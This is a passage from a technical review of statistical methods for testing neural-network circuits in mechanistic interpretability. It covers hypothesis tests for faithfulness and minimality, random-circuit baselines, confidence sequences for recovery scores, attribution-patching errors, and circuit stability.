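The assumption that removing a random path has little effect can fail. If the circuit lacks something the model uses, a random path may supply it, and removing that path then has a real effect. Necessary edges may look unnecessary by comparison. If the reference changes from removing random paths are all nearly zero, even an edge with a tiny effect counts as necessary.

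### Results for six circuits

Shi and colleagues tested two synthetic circuits and four that researchers had found by hand. They knew the correct synthetic circuits because software called Tracr had turned a short program into a transformer for each one. One program reverses a sequence and the other computes the proportion of x's in a sequence.

Two of the other circuits, induction and docstring, came from small attention-only models. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. The last two circuits came from GPT-2 small. One performs the greater-than task with the years above, and the other performs indirect object identification (IOI), which is choosing between "Mary" and "John" in the earlier SAE example.

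| Circuit | Equivalence (share of inputs where it outscores the model) | Independence (p-value) | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal (synthetic) | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Proportion (synthetic) | Pass (identical scores) | Pass (1.000) | Pass |
| Induction | Fail (3%) | Pass (0.669) | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail (10%) | Fail (0.01) | Pass |
| IOI | Fail (24%) | Fail (0.01) | Fail |
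| Greater-than | Fail (7%) | Fail (0.000) | Fail |

In both the paper and its conference version, the caption wrongly defines a tick as a rejected null, but the definitions and p-values show that it means a pass. Both versions also list the docstring circuit as minimal in the main text, while according to the appendix, only the induction and synthetic circuits are. Shi and colleagues also report in the conference appendix that fewer than half of the docstring edges differ significantly from the reference edges, so the docstring circuit's pass in the table is doubtful.

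The synthetic circuits were meant to validate the tests, but two of their three passes provide little evidence. A synthetic circuit scores the same as its model on every input, so it outscores the model on 0% of inputs, and the equivalence test's null hypothesis as written is false. Shi and colleagues recognise that the test can't handle ties, and count these circuits as passing anyway. In the independence test, a compiled model that gets every answer right may have the same score on every input. If so, the score is independent of everything, and any circuit would pass, including an empty one. The p-values of 1.000 are consistent with this.

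Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit one at a time, starting with those that had the smallest effects, to see how much of the circuit was unnecessary. They could remove about 20% of the IOI edges and 50% of the greater-than edges with little loss of faithfulness. The IOI circuit's faithfulness didn't decline steadily as edges were removed, partly because some of its attention heads make the right answer less likely.

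### When a weak test favours the circuit

In all three strict tests, a circuit passes when the test fails to reject the null hypothesis, so a researcher can improve a circuit's chance of passing by collecting less data. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the equivalence and independence tests' type II error, which here is the probability of passing a circuit that should fail.

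Suppose a circuit outscores its model on 24% of all possible inputs, the same share as the IOI circuit in the sample. With 20 inputs, the equivalence test rejects only if the circuit outscores the model on at most 3 or at least 17 of them, so the circuit would pass 74% of the time. With 100 inputs, it would pass only about 4% of the time.

The induction circuit passed the independence test with a p-value of 0.669, but its dataset contains only 40 sequences. If each sequence provides one pair of scores, even an ordinary correlation test would miss a true correlation of 0.3 about half the time. Passing is therefore weak evidence that knocking out the circuit removed everything relevant.

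The researcher can fix this by reversing the null hypothesis, as the bank did with its postcode claim. The null becomes "the circuit outscores the model on at most 40% or at least 60% of inputs". The researcher rejects this null, and the circuit passes, only if the observed share is close enough to 50% to rule out both possibilities at the 5% level. A circuit outside the permitted range then has at most a 5% chance of passing.

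This makes a lack of data count against the circuit. With 20 inputs, no result can reject the reversed null. With 100, the circuit passes only if it wins on 49, 50 or 51 inputs, so a circuit with a true win rate of exactly 50% would pass only 24% of the time. With 300, it passes if it wins on anywhere from 135 to 165 inputs, and the same circuit would pass about 93% of the time.

Win rates also ignore the size of the differences. A circuit that always scores 0.001 less than the model fails, while one that scores 5 points too high on half the inputs and 5 points too low on the rest passes. A better approach would be to choose a tolerance in advance and test the null hypothesis that the average absolute difference exceeds it. This would also solve the problem with ties.

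Reversing the independence test isn't enough, because independence is a poor measure of whether the model has lost an ability. With the circuit knocked out, the model's scores could be independent of the original ones even if it still did the task well. A statistically significant dependence can also be tiny. For the greater-than circuit, both the p-value and the HSIC round to 0.000. A more useful test would require the researcher to reject the null hypothesis that the model keeps at least 10% of its performance without the circuit.

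*Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) uses a criterion of this kind for behaviours that a model learns through additional training. After the circuit is switched off, the behaviour must not occur on any prompt in a separate verification set. Passing with 300 prompts rejects the null "the behaviour still occurs on at least 1% of prompts" at the 5% level, as in the bank's case. But the procedure tries larger and larger circuits on the same prompts until one passes, so the threshold would need to be corrected for the number of sizes tried.

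### Comparison with random circuits

Shi and colleagues also propose two tests that are more flexible and compare a circuit with random ones. To generate a random circuit, they start with no edges and add random paths from input to output until it reaches a chosen size.

In the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the proposed circuit is more faithful than fewer than 90% of random circuits. The statistic is the share of comparisons it wins, and rejecting the null means that it beats at least 90% of random circuits. With 100 random circuits, a circuit whose true win rate is exactly 90% has a 5.8% chance of winning at least 95 comparisons and a 2.4% chance of winning at least 96. The test therefore requires 96 wins at the 5% level. Its power depends on the true win rate:

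| True win rate | Probability of at least 96 wins in 100 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 44% |
| 99% | 99.7% |

A circuit that beats 95% of random circuits would therefore fail more often than it passes. With 1,000 random circuits, it would pass more than 99.9% of the time. Unlike in the strict tests, low power makes a circuit more likely to fail this test.

The IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits beat random circuits with 30% of the edges. Beating a random circuit that contains most of the model is less impressive than it may seem, because the random circuit can fail if a single important edge is missing. If a behaviour needs 50 particular edges and each has an independent 90% chance of being included, a random circuit contains all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

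Shi and colleagues calculated how often a random circuit contains the whole proposed circuit. If the proposed circuit contains exactly what the task needs, random circuits should match its faithfulness about that often. The induction circuit came closer to this ideal than the docstring circuit.

In the partial necessity test, the statistic is the share of comparisons in which knocking out the proposed circuit does more damage than knocking out a random circuit. The null hypothesis is that this happens for at most 90% of random circuits, so rejecting it means that the proposed circuit matters more than most random ones. All four circuits found by hand passed when the random circuits came from the rest of the model, but the docstring circuit failed when random circuits of the same size came from the whole model.

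Random circuits are a fair comparison for a circuit that a researcher proposed without searching, but most circuits come from a search for the most faithful edges. Suppose a researcher draws 1,000 random circuits, keeps the most faithful one and tests it against 100 new random circuits on the same inputs. That circuit would beat 99.9% of them on average and almost always pass the test. It might also pass on new inputs, because some random circuits really are more faithful than others. Rejecting the null would then be correct, but the researcher would still have no reason to think she had found the mechanism.

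### The effect of replacement values

With symmetric token replacement, knocking out the *entire* model did less damage than knocking out the IOI or greater-than circuit alone. This did not happen with zero ablation.

Replacing only the values in a circuit can change a model's output more than replacing every value. Suppose the full model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John". If we replace every value with one from a sentence that contains neither name, the model effectively processes that other sentence, and the gap falls to about 0, a change of 4. If we replace only the circuit's values, later components receive a mixture from the two sentences, and the model might then score "John" 1 point above "Mary", a change of 5. Shi and colleagues conclude that knockout damage is not enough to judge a circuit, particularly with symmetric token replacement.

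The replacement values also affect tests that keep the circuit and replace everything else. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) used such a test on groups of attention heads in language models, replacing about a thousand other heads. When the replacement values were too far from the heads' normal outputs, the later layers received inputs unlike any they had received before, and the test could not distinguish better groups from worse ones. It could when the replacement values were averages over similar prompts.

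Knocking out an important attention head can also appear harmless if the measure of performance, such as accuracy, is already as low as it can get. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) demonstrates this in GPT-2 small. It recommends using a continuous measure with room to change, and comparing the head with matched random heads on data that wasn't used to choose it. It also advises checking that the software removes the right values, because it found that results depend on how the ablation is implemented.

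### Newer circuits and larger models

Much of the recent work on evaluating circuits ranks the methods that find them. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does this for four tasks and models of up to 8 billion parameters. It measures how faithful each method's circuits are at many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and combines the results into one number. This can show that one method is better than another, but it gives no error rate for the claim that a particular circuit is right.

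Researchers who test individual circuits usually compare them with random ones, and the differences are large. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) searched GPT-2 and three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters for circuits that track whether a noun refers to something living. At the size where each circuit first reached 85% faithfulness, it was 86 to 94 percentage points more faithful than random circuits, so the random circuits must have recovered almost none of the models' behaviour.

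This also makes random baselines easy to beat. In one set of analyses from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all six tests involving random baselines were significant after FDR correction, compared with 32 of the other 154. A more demanding test would compare the proposed circuit with versions of it that have a few edges swapped for others. If the proposed circuit outperformed those versions, that would be evidence for the particular edges the researcher chose.

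*Query Circuits* (2025) looks for the circuit behind a model's answer to a single prompt. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, the model without its circuit had a faithfulness score of about 0.1 to 0.2, roughly the same as random circuits. *Query Circuits* takes this as evidence that the circuits are necessary. But the partial necessity test compares the model without its circuit to the model after removing a random circuit of the same size. Without that comparison, we don't know whether removing any set of edges that large would have done as much damage.

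Li, Khargonekar and Shen's *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) provides stronger evidence because they chose attention heads on one task and tested them on another. They gave Pythia-410M sequences of the letters B and C and measured how changing the number of each letter shifted the model's preference between two answers. Removing selected sets of 1 to 12 heads eliminated 66–92% of this shift. Removing random sets with the same number of heads in each layer eliminated only 2–7%.

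Li and colleagues then tested whether heads chosen using only letter prompts also affected answers to questions about written reports, such as whether more reports describe an item as open than as closed. Removing eight of these heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for matched random sets. Overfitting to the letter prompts can't easily explain this result. But the effect is modest, and Li and colleagues stress that changing the output by replacing heads within the full model does not prove that those heads could do the task alone.

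### Is there a smallest circuit?

A circuit can be "minimal" in several senses. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes a weak sense, in which the circuit has at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful, and a stronger sense, in which removing any component makes it unfaithful. The strongest sense is that no smaller faithful circuit exists, which neither of these guarantees. The test of Shi and colleagues removes one edge at a time and is closest to the second sense.

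If two edges can do the same job, testing each edge alone makes both look unnecessary, just as testing single features did for the applicant with a high salary and large savings. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, then checks whether removing each edge alone makes the circuit unfaithful. By this standard, every edge was necessary in circuits with at most eight edges, but no edge was necessary in the largest docstring circuit, an extreme case of this problem.

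For very small circuits, a researcher can avoid the problem by testing every combination of edges. *Circuit Condensation* did this for 19 circuits, testing 5,952 combinations in total. The number of combinations doubles with each additional edge, so a circuit with 30 edges has more than a billion.

Some behaviours may have no small circuit. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* identified heads that together reproduced the behaviour in three model families, within the layers where the mechanism operates. But the most important head in the Qwen model contributed only 0.14 nats, a change of about 13% in the odds of the answer. The paper did not test whether individual heads become necessary once others are removed, so it can't rule out that they compensate for each other.

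### Testing what the parts do

All five tests by Shi and colleagues concern which edges belong to a circuit. A circuit could pass all of them even if the researchers who found it were wrong about what its components compute. Testing a claim about what the components compute requires a prediction about a specific change in the output, as in causal scrubbing.

*Circuit Condensation* made such a prediction for IOI. In the published account, certain heads carry information about which name is repeated, so exchanging that information between two prompts should flip the model's answer. In the further-trained model, the answer flipped as predicted in 93% of pairs. To test whether the location matters, the same exchange was made through a random set of edges of equal size, and it worked in only 3% of pairs. A deliberately wrong hypothesis about the mechanism, used to test whether the description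 matters, worked in none. In the original model, the predicted flip occurred in only 64.5% of pairs, so the published description fits the further-trained model much better than the original model it was written to describe.

Synthetic circuits let researchers measure how often such descriptions are wrong. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, had language models examine 163 labelled components from 84 small transformers with known circuits. The models proposed what each component does and tested the proposal with interventions. The best model assigned the right one of five roles to 79% of components, compared with 44% for always choosing the most common role.

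The written descriptions were less accurate. The best model scored 0.59, where 1 means every description was correct. The stronger models usually formed hypotheses that fitted their observations, and most failures came later, from incomplete test plans, coding errors, or questions the tests left unresolved. Khan and colleagues also tried the method on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, where the best model correctly described 8 of 10 components. That result is harder to interpret than the synthetic ones because there is no known program to compare the descriptions with.

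## How many interventions does a reliable circuit score need?

A circuit's score is an average over a sample of prompts and interventions, and another sample would give a different score. Asiaee works out how many runs it takes to support a claim such as "this circuit recovers at least 90% of the behaviour". The null hypothesis is that the true average is below 0.90, and rejecting it certifies the claim.

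### What the average is over

A circuit's true average score depends on the distributions of inputs and interventions, which the researcher has to specify. To estimate a recovery score, she draws pairs of clean and corrupted prompts and patches the circuit's activations for each pair. If the circuit is fixed, only the prompts vary.

She can also score a simplified version of a network, such as one with half its hidden units removed. She draws two images, picks at random which of the remaining units to swap between them, and makes the same swaps in the original network and the simplified one. The run scores 1 if the two networks then predict the same digit and 0 if they don't. The simplified network's fidelity is the average score across runs.

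### Choosing the number of runs in advance

For *n* independent runs with scores between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

|observed average − true average| ≤ √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

Solving for *n* gives ln(2/δ) / (2 × half-width²), where the half-width is the permitted distance on either side of the observed average. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(2/δ) is 3.69. A half-width of 0.05 therefore needs 738 runs, and a half-width of 0.01 needs 18,445. These numbers are the same for networks of any size.

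The bound allows for the worst case, in which half of the scores are 0 and half are 1. Most circuit scores vary much less. If their standard deviation is 0.1, the usual normal approximation gives a half-width of 0.01 after about 385 runs. Asiaee accepts intervals based on this approximation when the sample is large and the researcher fixes its size beforehand.

### Stopping when the result looks good

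A researcher may look at the score after 100 runs, again after 500, and stop once it looks good enough. Each look is another chance for a false positive. If she repeats an ordinary 5% test of a true null hypothesis after each of ten equal batches, she will reject it at least once about 19% of the time. If she kept collecting data and testing forever, she would be certain to reject it eventually.

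A confidence sequence solves this problem. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can then check the results as often as she likes and stop for any reason.

A researcher can construct such a sequence by dividing the permitted 5% error among the looks. Asiaee gives look *n* a share proportional to 1/*n*², so the first look gets 3.04%, the second 0.76% and the third 0.34%, and the shares of all the looks add up to 5%. The researcher then applies Hoeffding's inequality at each look, with that look's share as δ. This makes the intervals much wider. After 738 runs the half-width is 0.109 instead of 0.05, and getting it down to 0.05 takes 4,172 runs. Howard and colleagues have a better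 construction, whose intervals are never more than twice as wide as the ordinary fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size.

### Betting against each possible average

The betting tests for concepts started with a wealth of 1 and rejected the null when wealth reached 20. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, build a confidence sequence by playing a separate game of this kind against every possible value *m* of the true average. The payoff in game *m* is the score minus *m*, so each run multiplies the wealth by 1 + stake × (score − *m*). If *m* is the true average, the game is fair, and its wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. At any point, the interval contains every *m* for which wealth has not yet reached 20. The researcher must choose each stake before she sees the next score, but she can base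 it on earlier ones.

Suppose the first four recovery scores are 1.00, 0.96, 0.80 and 1.00, and she always stakes 0.5:

| Score | Wealth in the game against 0.90 | Wealth in the game against 0.97 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.050 | 1.015 |
| 0.96 | 1.082 | 1.010 |
| 0.80 | 1.027 | 0.924 |
| 1.00 | 1.079 | 0.938 |

If these four scores kept repeating, her wealth in the game against 0.90 would pass 20 on run 157. She could then exclude 0.90 and everything below it, which would certify the claim. Her wealth in the game against 0.97 shrinks because the scores average only 0.94. To exclude 0.97, she would need a negative stake, which increases her wealth when scores are low. Asiaee's software starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after every run, keeping it between −0.5 and 0.5.

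Betting needs fewer runs when scores vary little, while the Hoeffding intervals don't adjust for low variance. Asiaee tested the extreme case by comparing a network with an exact copy of itself, so that every run scored 1. Certifying a fidelity of 0.90 took 889 runs with the Hoeffding sequence and 64 with betting. With a stake of 0.5, betting needs at least 62 runs, because each agreement raises wealth by only 5%. A researcher who fixed the sample size in advance would need 29 runs, since a network with a fidelity of 0.90 would agree 29 times in a row only 4.7% of the time.

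### Simplified networks for reading digits

Asiaee trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and reduced its second hidden layer from 512 units to 64, 128 or 256. One method merged units, another kept those whose activations varied most, and a third kept units at random.

When each remaining unit had a 50% chance of being swapped, no simplified network came close to a fidelity of 0.90. The best reached 0.689. With a 10% chance, several passed:

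| Simplified network | Estimated fidelity | Runs to certify 0.90, Hoeffding | Runs to certify 0.90, betting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged, 64 units | 0.929 | More than 10,000 | 1,813 |
| Merged, 128 units | 0.956 | 3,393 | 131 |
| Merged, 256 units | 0.984 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Most variable, 128 units | 0.917 | More than 10,000 | 4,725 |
| Most variable, 256 units | 0.990 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Random, 256 units | 0.954 | 3,549 | 249 |

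Certification takes longest when the fidelity is only just above the threshold. The number of runs also varies greatly by chance, so a single stopping time is a poor guide for planning. When Asiaee repeated the 4,725-run evaluation five times in another experiment, the median was 1,217 runs.

A fourth method, which Asiaee calls hard pruning, had a fidelity of about 0.10 at every size tested between 32 and 384 units, as expected from guessing among ten digits. Yet keeping 384 randomly chosen units gave a fidelity of 0.988 with 10% swaps. A method that does so much worse than random selection may have a bug, and a narrow confidence interval can't reveal one.

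The choice of score can also change the result. In one comparison with a swap probability of 50%, Asiaee measured a fidelity of 0.674 by counting matching predictions and 0.578 by comparing the networks' predicted probabilities. The confidence intervals did not overlap, though they did at swap probabilities of 20% or less.

### Do the intervals contain the true value often enough?

Asiaee repeated an evaluation 500 times in each of several settings and counted how often the interval contained the true value (its coverage). The main text reports coverage of 0.930 to 1.000 for the betting intervals. The appendix shows that the 0.930 comes from 90% intervals, so it does not violate a 95% guarantee. Asiaee checked those intervals after every ten runs and stopped as soon as they excluded a chosen value. Under the same procedure, the 95% intervals had a coverage of 0.966, so they met their guarantee.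 The Hoeffding intervals contained the true value every time, another sign that they are wider than necessary.

### Certifying circuits in GPT-2 small

For the IOI task, Asiaee tested five circuits of increasing size:

| Circuit | Estimated recovery | Runs to certify 0.95, betting | Runs to certify 0.90, betting | Runs to certify 0.90, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 heads | 0.964 | 840 | 110 | More than 2,000 |
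| 7 heads | 0.959 | 1,545 | 118 | More than 2,000 |
| 9 heads | 0.970 | 413 | 104 | 1,973 |
| 11 heads | 0.971 | 369 | 104 | 1,954 |
| 13 heads | 0.972 | 357 | 102 | 1,875 |

Betting cuts the number of runs from 1,875 to 102, but its advantage over a well-planned fixed sample would be smaller. The 1,875 figure comes from the Hoeffding *sequence*, which allows unlimited looks at the data but needs many extra runs to do so. If a researcher had committed to 356 runs and observed the same average of 0.972, the fixed-sample Hoeffding bound would have certified a score of at least 0.90.

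The results also show the limits of the recovery score. Three heads score almost as high as 13 and higher than seven. These three are name movers, which copy the chosen name to the output. Their activations in the clean run already reflect the work of earlier heads, so copying those activations can restore the answer even if the model normally needs the earlier heads to do the task. High recovery shows that the activations carry the answer, but not that the three heads can compute it. More runs would only measure the same quantity more precisely. Testing whether the other heads are needed requires removing them, as in the circuit tests of Shi and colleagues.

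Limiting the score to between 0 and 1 can also hide errors. If a patch makes the model's preference for the right name 50% stronger than in the clean run, its recovery is 1.5, which counts as 1. A circuit that did this on every prompt would get a perfect score. This could happen if the circuit left out heads that normally weaken the preference for the right name.

### Looking for failures without biasing the score

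A researcher who has found some failures may want to run more interventions like them, but averaging all the runs equally would then make the explanation look worse than it is. Suppose 10% of interventions are risky and lead to disagreement 50% of the time, while the rest do so 1% of the time. The true disagreement rate is 5.9%. If she draws 70% of her runs from the declared distribution and 30% from the risky group, 37% of all runs are risky and the observed disagreement rate is about 19%.

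Asiaee corrects this by weighting each run. The weight is the intervention's probability under the declared distribution divided by its probability under the sampling scheme. A risky run gets a weight of 0.10/0.37 = 0.27, any other run gets 0.90/0.63 = 1.43, and the expected weighted average is 5.9% again. Because 70% of runs come from the declared distribution, no weight can exceed 1/0.7, or 1.43. The researcher can change how she picks the other 30% as results come in, provided she decides how to pick each run before seeing its score.

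The correction removes the bias, but in Asiaee's experiments the method did not save runs. These are the median numbers over five repetitions:

| Sampling | Certify that fidelity is at least 0.90 | Certify that fidelity is below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| From the declared distribution | 1,217 | 88 |
| Favouring units with large outgoing weights | 1,708 | 201 |
| Favouring units involved in earlier failures | 3,800 | 118 |

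The two columns concern different simplified networks. Sampling from the declared distribution had the lowest median for both, though five repetitions are too few to rank the methods reliably. Part of the slowdown occurs because the software divides weighted scores by 1.43 to keep them between 0 and 1. An agreement then raises wealth by at most 3.5% instead of 5%, so certifying 0.90 takes at least 88 runs instead of 62. Targeted sampling is still useful for collecting failures to study.

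### Comparing and scanning

To compare two explanations, a researcher should run both on the same inputs with the same interventions and estimate the average difference. The effect of inputs that are hard for both then largely cancels out. Asiaee compared merging with random selection at 256 units and 50% swaps, and found a difference of 0.033. The Hoeffding interval had a half-width of 0.067 and the betting interval had a half-width of 0.016, so only the betting interval excluded zero.

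If the researcher scans many components and reports the best, she also has to correct for multiple testing. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so the Bonferroni correction raises the number of runs needed for a half-width of 0.05 from 738 to 1,732 per head, or about 249,000 for the whole scan. With betting, the wealth required for a rejection rises from 20 to 2,880. If wealth grows by 3.5% a run, reaching that threshold takes 232 runs instead of 88. Asiaee suggests dropping clearly weak candidates early, and sees controlling the false discovery rate as the natural replacement for Bonferroni.

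### The errors of gradient shortcuts

Scanning single neurons this way is impractical in large models. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a model with 70 billion parameters has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore often use attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every patch on a pair of prompts from two ordinary runs and one gradient calculation:

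estimated effect = (new activation − old activation) × slope of the output at the old activation.

Estimating a patch's effect from the slope treats the model's response as a straight line, so the estimate can be far off. The weight an attention head gives a token follows an S-shaped logistic curve, which is nearly flat at both ends. If a patch moves the input of the standard logistic curve from 6 to −2, the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.12, a drop of 0.88, but the slope at 6 predicts a drop of only 0.02.

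Kramár and colleagues found a second way for attribution patching to miss important components. A component can affect the output both directly and through later layers, and the two effects can nearly cancel. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A 10% error could change the indirect effect to −0.99, which would reduce the estimated total to 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Their improved method recalculates the attention weights exactly. It also repeats the gradient calculation with one layer blocked at a time, so that the same effects don't cancel every time.

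Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured attribution patching's errors for 14 combinations of model and task. For the five heads with the largest true effects, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In GPT-2 small, a head that detects repeated names in the IOI task had a true effect of 0.765, the 7th largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. A researcher who used these estimates to choose 20 heads for exact patching would not have tested it. Zhang and Wang list this head among 23 known parts of the IOI circuit, so Asiaee's largest circuit, which has 13 heads, is incomplete.

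Zhang and Wang add a correction for the curvature of the model's response, which raised this head's estimate to 0.404 and its rank to 12th. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the top-five error on the IOI task in GPT-2 from 18% to 3%. On factual recall in Pythia-410M, one step reduced the error from 69% to 66%, and five steps reduced it only to 64%. If the response were smooth, five steps should leave about 1/25 of the error that one step leaves. Most of the error on that task probably has another cause, or the response is too abrupt for the correction to follow.

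They also compute a reliability score, the size of the curvature correction relative to the original estimate. In Pythia-410M, flagging every component with a score above 0.3 caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. However, 64% of the flagged estimates were off by half or less.

Averaging over more prompts would not remove these errors, because they tend not to cancel out. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that a component's error tends to recur from prompt to prompt, and that the errors left after averaging mostly share one sign. As prompts are added, a confidence interval for a gradient score would therefore narrow around the wrong number.

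Zhang and colleagues estimate the average error of each component's gradient scores by patching the component exactly on a few prompts, then add this error to its scores on all the other prompts. The correction reduced the error of the average effects by 75–79% on factual completion, but increased it by 52% on the IOI task in one model. Selection bias probably caused the increase, because they had measured heads only on prompts where the estimated effect was large, and the errors on those prompts may not be typical.

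Gradients do less harm when they only guide the choice of interventions. A bad gradient wastes runs but does not bias the average if a researcher uses gradients to choose the extra 30% of runs in Asiaee's scheme, patches each chosen component exactly and applies the weights. But if she uses gradients to shortlist components, she needs to know which ones she may have missed.

Kramár and colleagues test whether a shortlist has missed an important component, using the null hypothesis "at least one component outside the shortlist has an effect of size θ or more". They patch many random subsets of components and, for each component, compare the average result of the subsets that contain it with that of the subsets that don't. They can reject the null only if they rule out an effect of size θ or more for every component outside the shortlist, so the overall p-value is the largest of the individual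 ones and they don't need a Bonferroni correction. The smallest θ for which they can reject the null is an upper limit on the effects they missed. The test assumes that the effects of patching several components roughly add up, so it could miss a component if another can take over its function.

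## Can incompatible explanations pass the same tests?

Two researchers who study the same behaviour in the same network may report different circuits. One possible reason is variance. Their prompts or settings differed, and a larger sample and an agreed procedure would bring their results closer together. Another is non-identifiability, which means that both circuits pass every test the researchers apply. More runs of those tests would make each circuit's score more precise, but no number of runs could rule out either circuit.

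### How much do circuits vary?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) measures the variance of two methods, edge attribution patching (EAP) and EAP-IG. EAP applies attribution patching to the connections, or edges, between components. EAP-IG does the same but averages the gradient over several steps. Both methods score every edge on each prompt, average the scores across prompts and build a circuit from the highest-scoring edges.

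The scores vary a lot between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact effect was often about half its mean, and the standard deviation of EAP's estimate was often larger than its mean. A slightly different set of prompts can therefore move many edges across the cutoff.

Méloux and colleagues created 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original one with replacement (a bootstrap), and found a circuit for each. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. The index averaged 0.561 across all models and tasks. Two circuits of 100 edges with this overlap would share about 72. Newly generated datasets gave a higher average of 0.790. A large bootstrap dataset contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some several times, so the bootstrap may overstate how much a new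 sample would change the circuit.

Changing the settings had an even larger effect. For the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 edges that shared only three edges. Both circuits disagreed with the full model on about 20% of prompts, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either. On the IOI task, the circuits also overlapped little, but all of them disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. Because these circuits were poor explanations, we can learn little from them about how much good explanations vary.

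Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap datasets. The overlap measure counts all edges equally, so changes in minor edges could hide a stable core. Méloux and colleagues also stress that unstable circuits do not prove non-identifiability, because some of the variation might disappear with more data or better estimates.

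### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether circuits that look different also work differently. The experimenters searched five Pythia models for circuits that continue a repeated sequence of random words. They drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to very common, plus a mixed control, and ran the search three times per model in each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

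In the largest model, the average overlap was 0.385 between circuits from the same band and 0.366 between circuits from different bands. The experimenters took the edges common to all five conditions, added the edges found for only one band, and measured the gain in accuracy. If the added edges handled rare words, for example, they should have helped mainly with rare words. But in the largest model, the gain on other bands was 97% as large as the gain on the edges' own band. In the smallest model, it was 81% as large.

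The same method did find a difference in small transformers that used separate components for two different rules, so it can detect distinct mechanisms. It could have missed an advantage of less than about one to three percentage points, and it did not test for differences between token positions or between features inside a component. The circuits were also not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were 92% accurate on common words, but circuits found with common words were only 72% accurate on rarer words. The paper attributes this gap to circuit size, since the circuits for rarer words had more edges.

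Many evaluations would have hidden these differences because they keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections the search rejected. This practice raised the measured accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven analytic choices instead of the wording and found circuits that were not functionally interchangeable. A researcher who finds two different circuits therefore has to test each on the other's inputs before she can say whether the difference matters.

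The opposite mistake is also possible, because one circuit can contain several mechanisms. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed addition problems with prompts that list which object is in which box and leave the model to name the contents of one box. These are the faithfulness scores in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where 1 matches the full model:

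| Prompts used to find the circuit | Addition | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit looks like a good explanation of both tasks, but it mostly combines two circuits that don't work for each other's task. Only 2% of its edges were in neither circuit.

Rai and colleagues suspect that ordinary datasets mix mechanisms too. They compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. Only one circuit did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7. They ignored shortfalls that the choice of test prompts could explain, but this doesn't account for variation between repeated searches, so some failures may reflect unstable circuits. They propose grouping prompts with similar edge scores before searching for a circuit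 in each group, and treat the groups as hypotheses to test.

### Certifying that a circuit is stable

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a guarantee that holds under small changes to the dataset. They delete each example with probability *d*, run any circuit-finding method on what remains, and repeat this many times. They certify that a component belongs in the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the runs, and that it doesn't belong if it is absent from more than that share. Otherwise they abstain and leave the component out.

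The certificate covers any combination of up to *r* insertions, deletions and substitutions in the original dataset, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(d), rounded down.

To see why, suppose someone changes *r* examples. With probability *d*^*r*, the random deletions remove all of them, and the remaining examples are the same as they would have been without the changes. The changes can therefore shift a component's inclusion rate by at most 1 − *d*^*r*. With τ = 0.9 and *d* = 0.9, *r* is 4 and the largest shift is 0.34, so a certified component still appears in more than half of the runs.

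The formula rules out a change from certified inclusion to certified exclusion, but not a change to abstention. The inclusion rate could fall from 0.91 to 0.80, for example, and the method would then abstain. Anani and colleagues' statement that the decision itself stays the same is therefore slightly too strong. The guarantee also requires deleting most of the data. With *d* = 0.9, each run uses about a tenth of the examples, but with *d* = 0.5 and the same τ, the guarantee doesn't cover even one change.

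In experiments on language tasks, certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones at equal or higher accuracy. But the certificate does not measure accuracy. A method that returned the same 100 edges for any data would get a perfect certificate.

### Two pathways that do the same job

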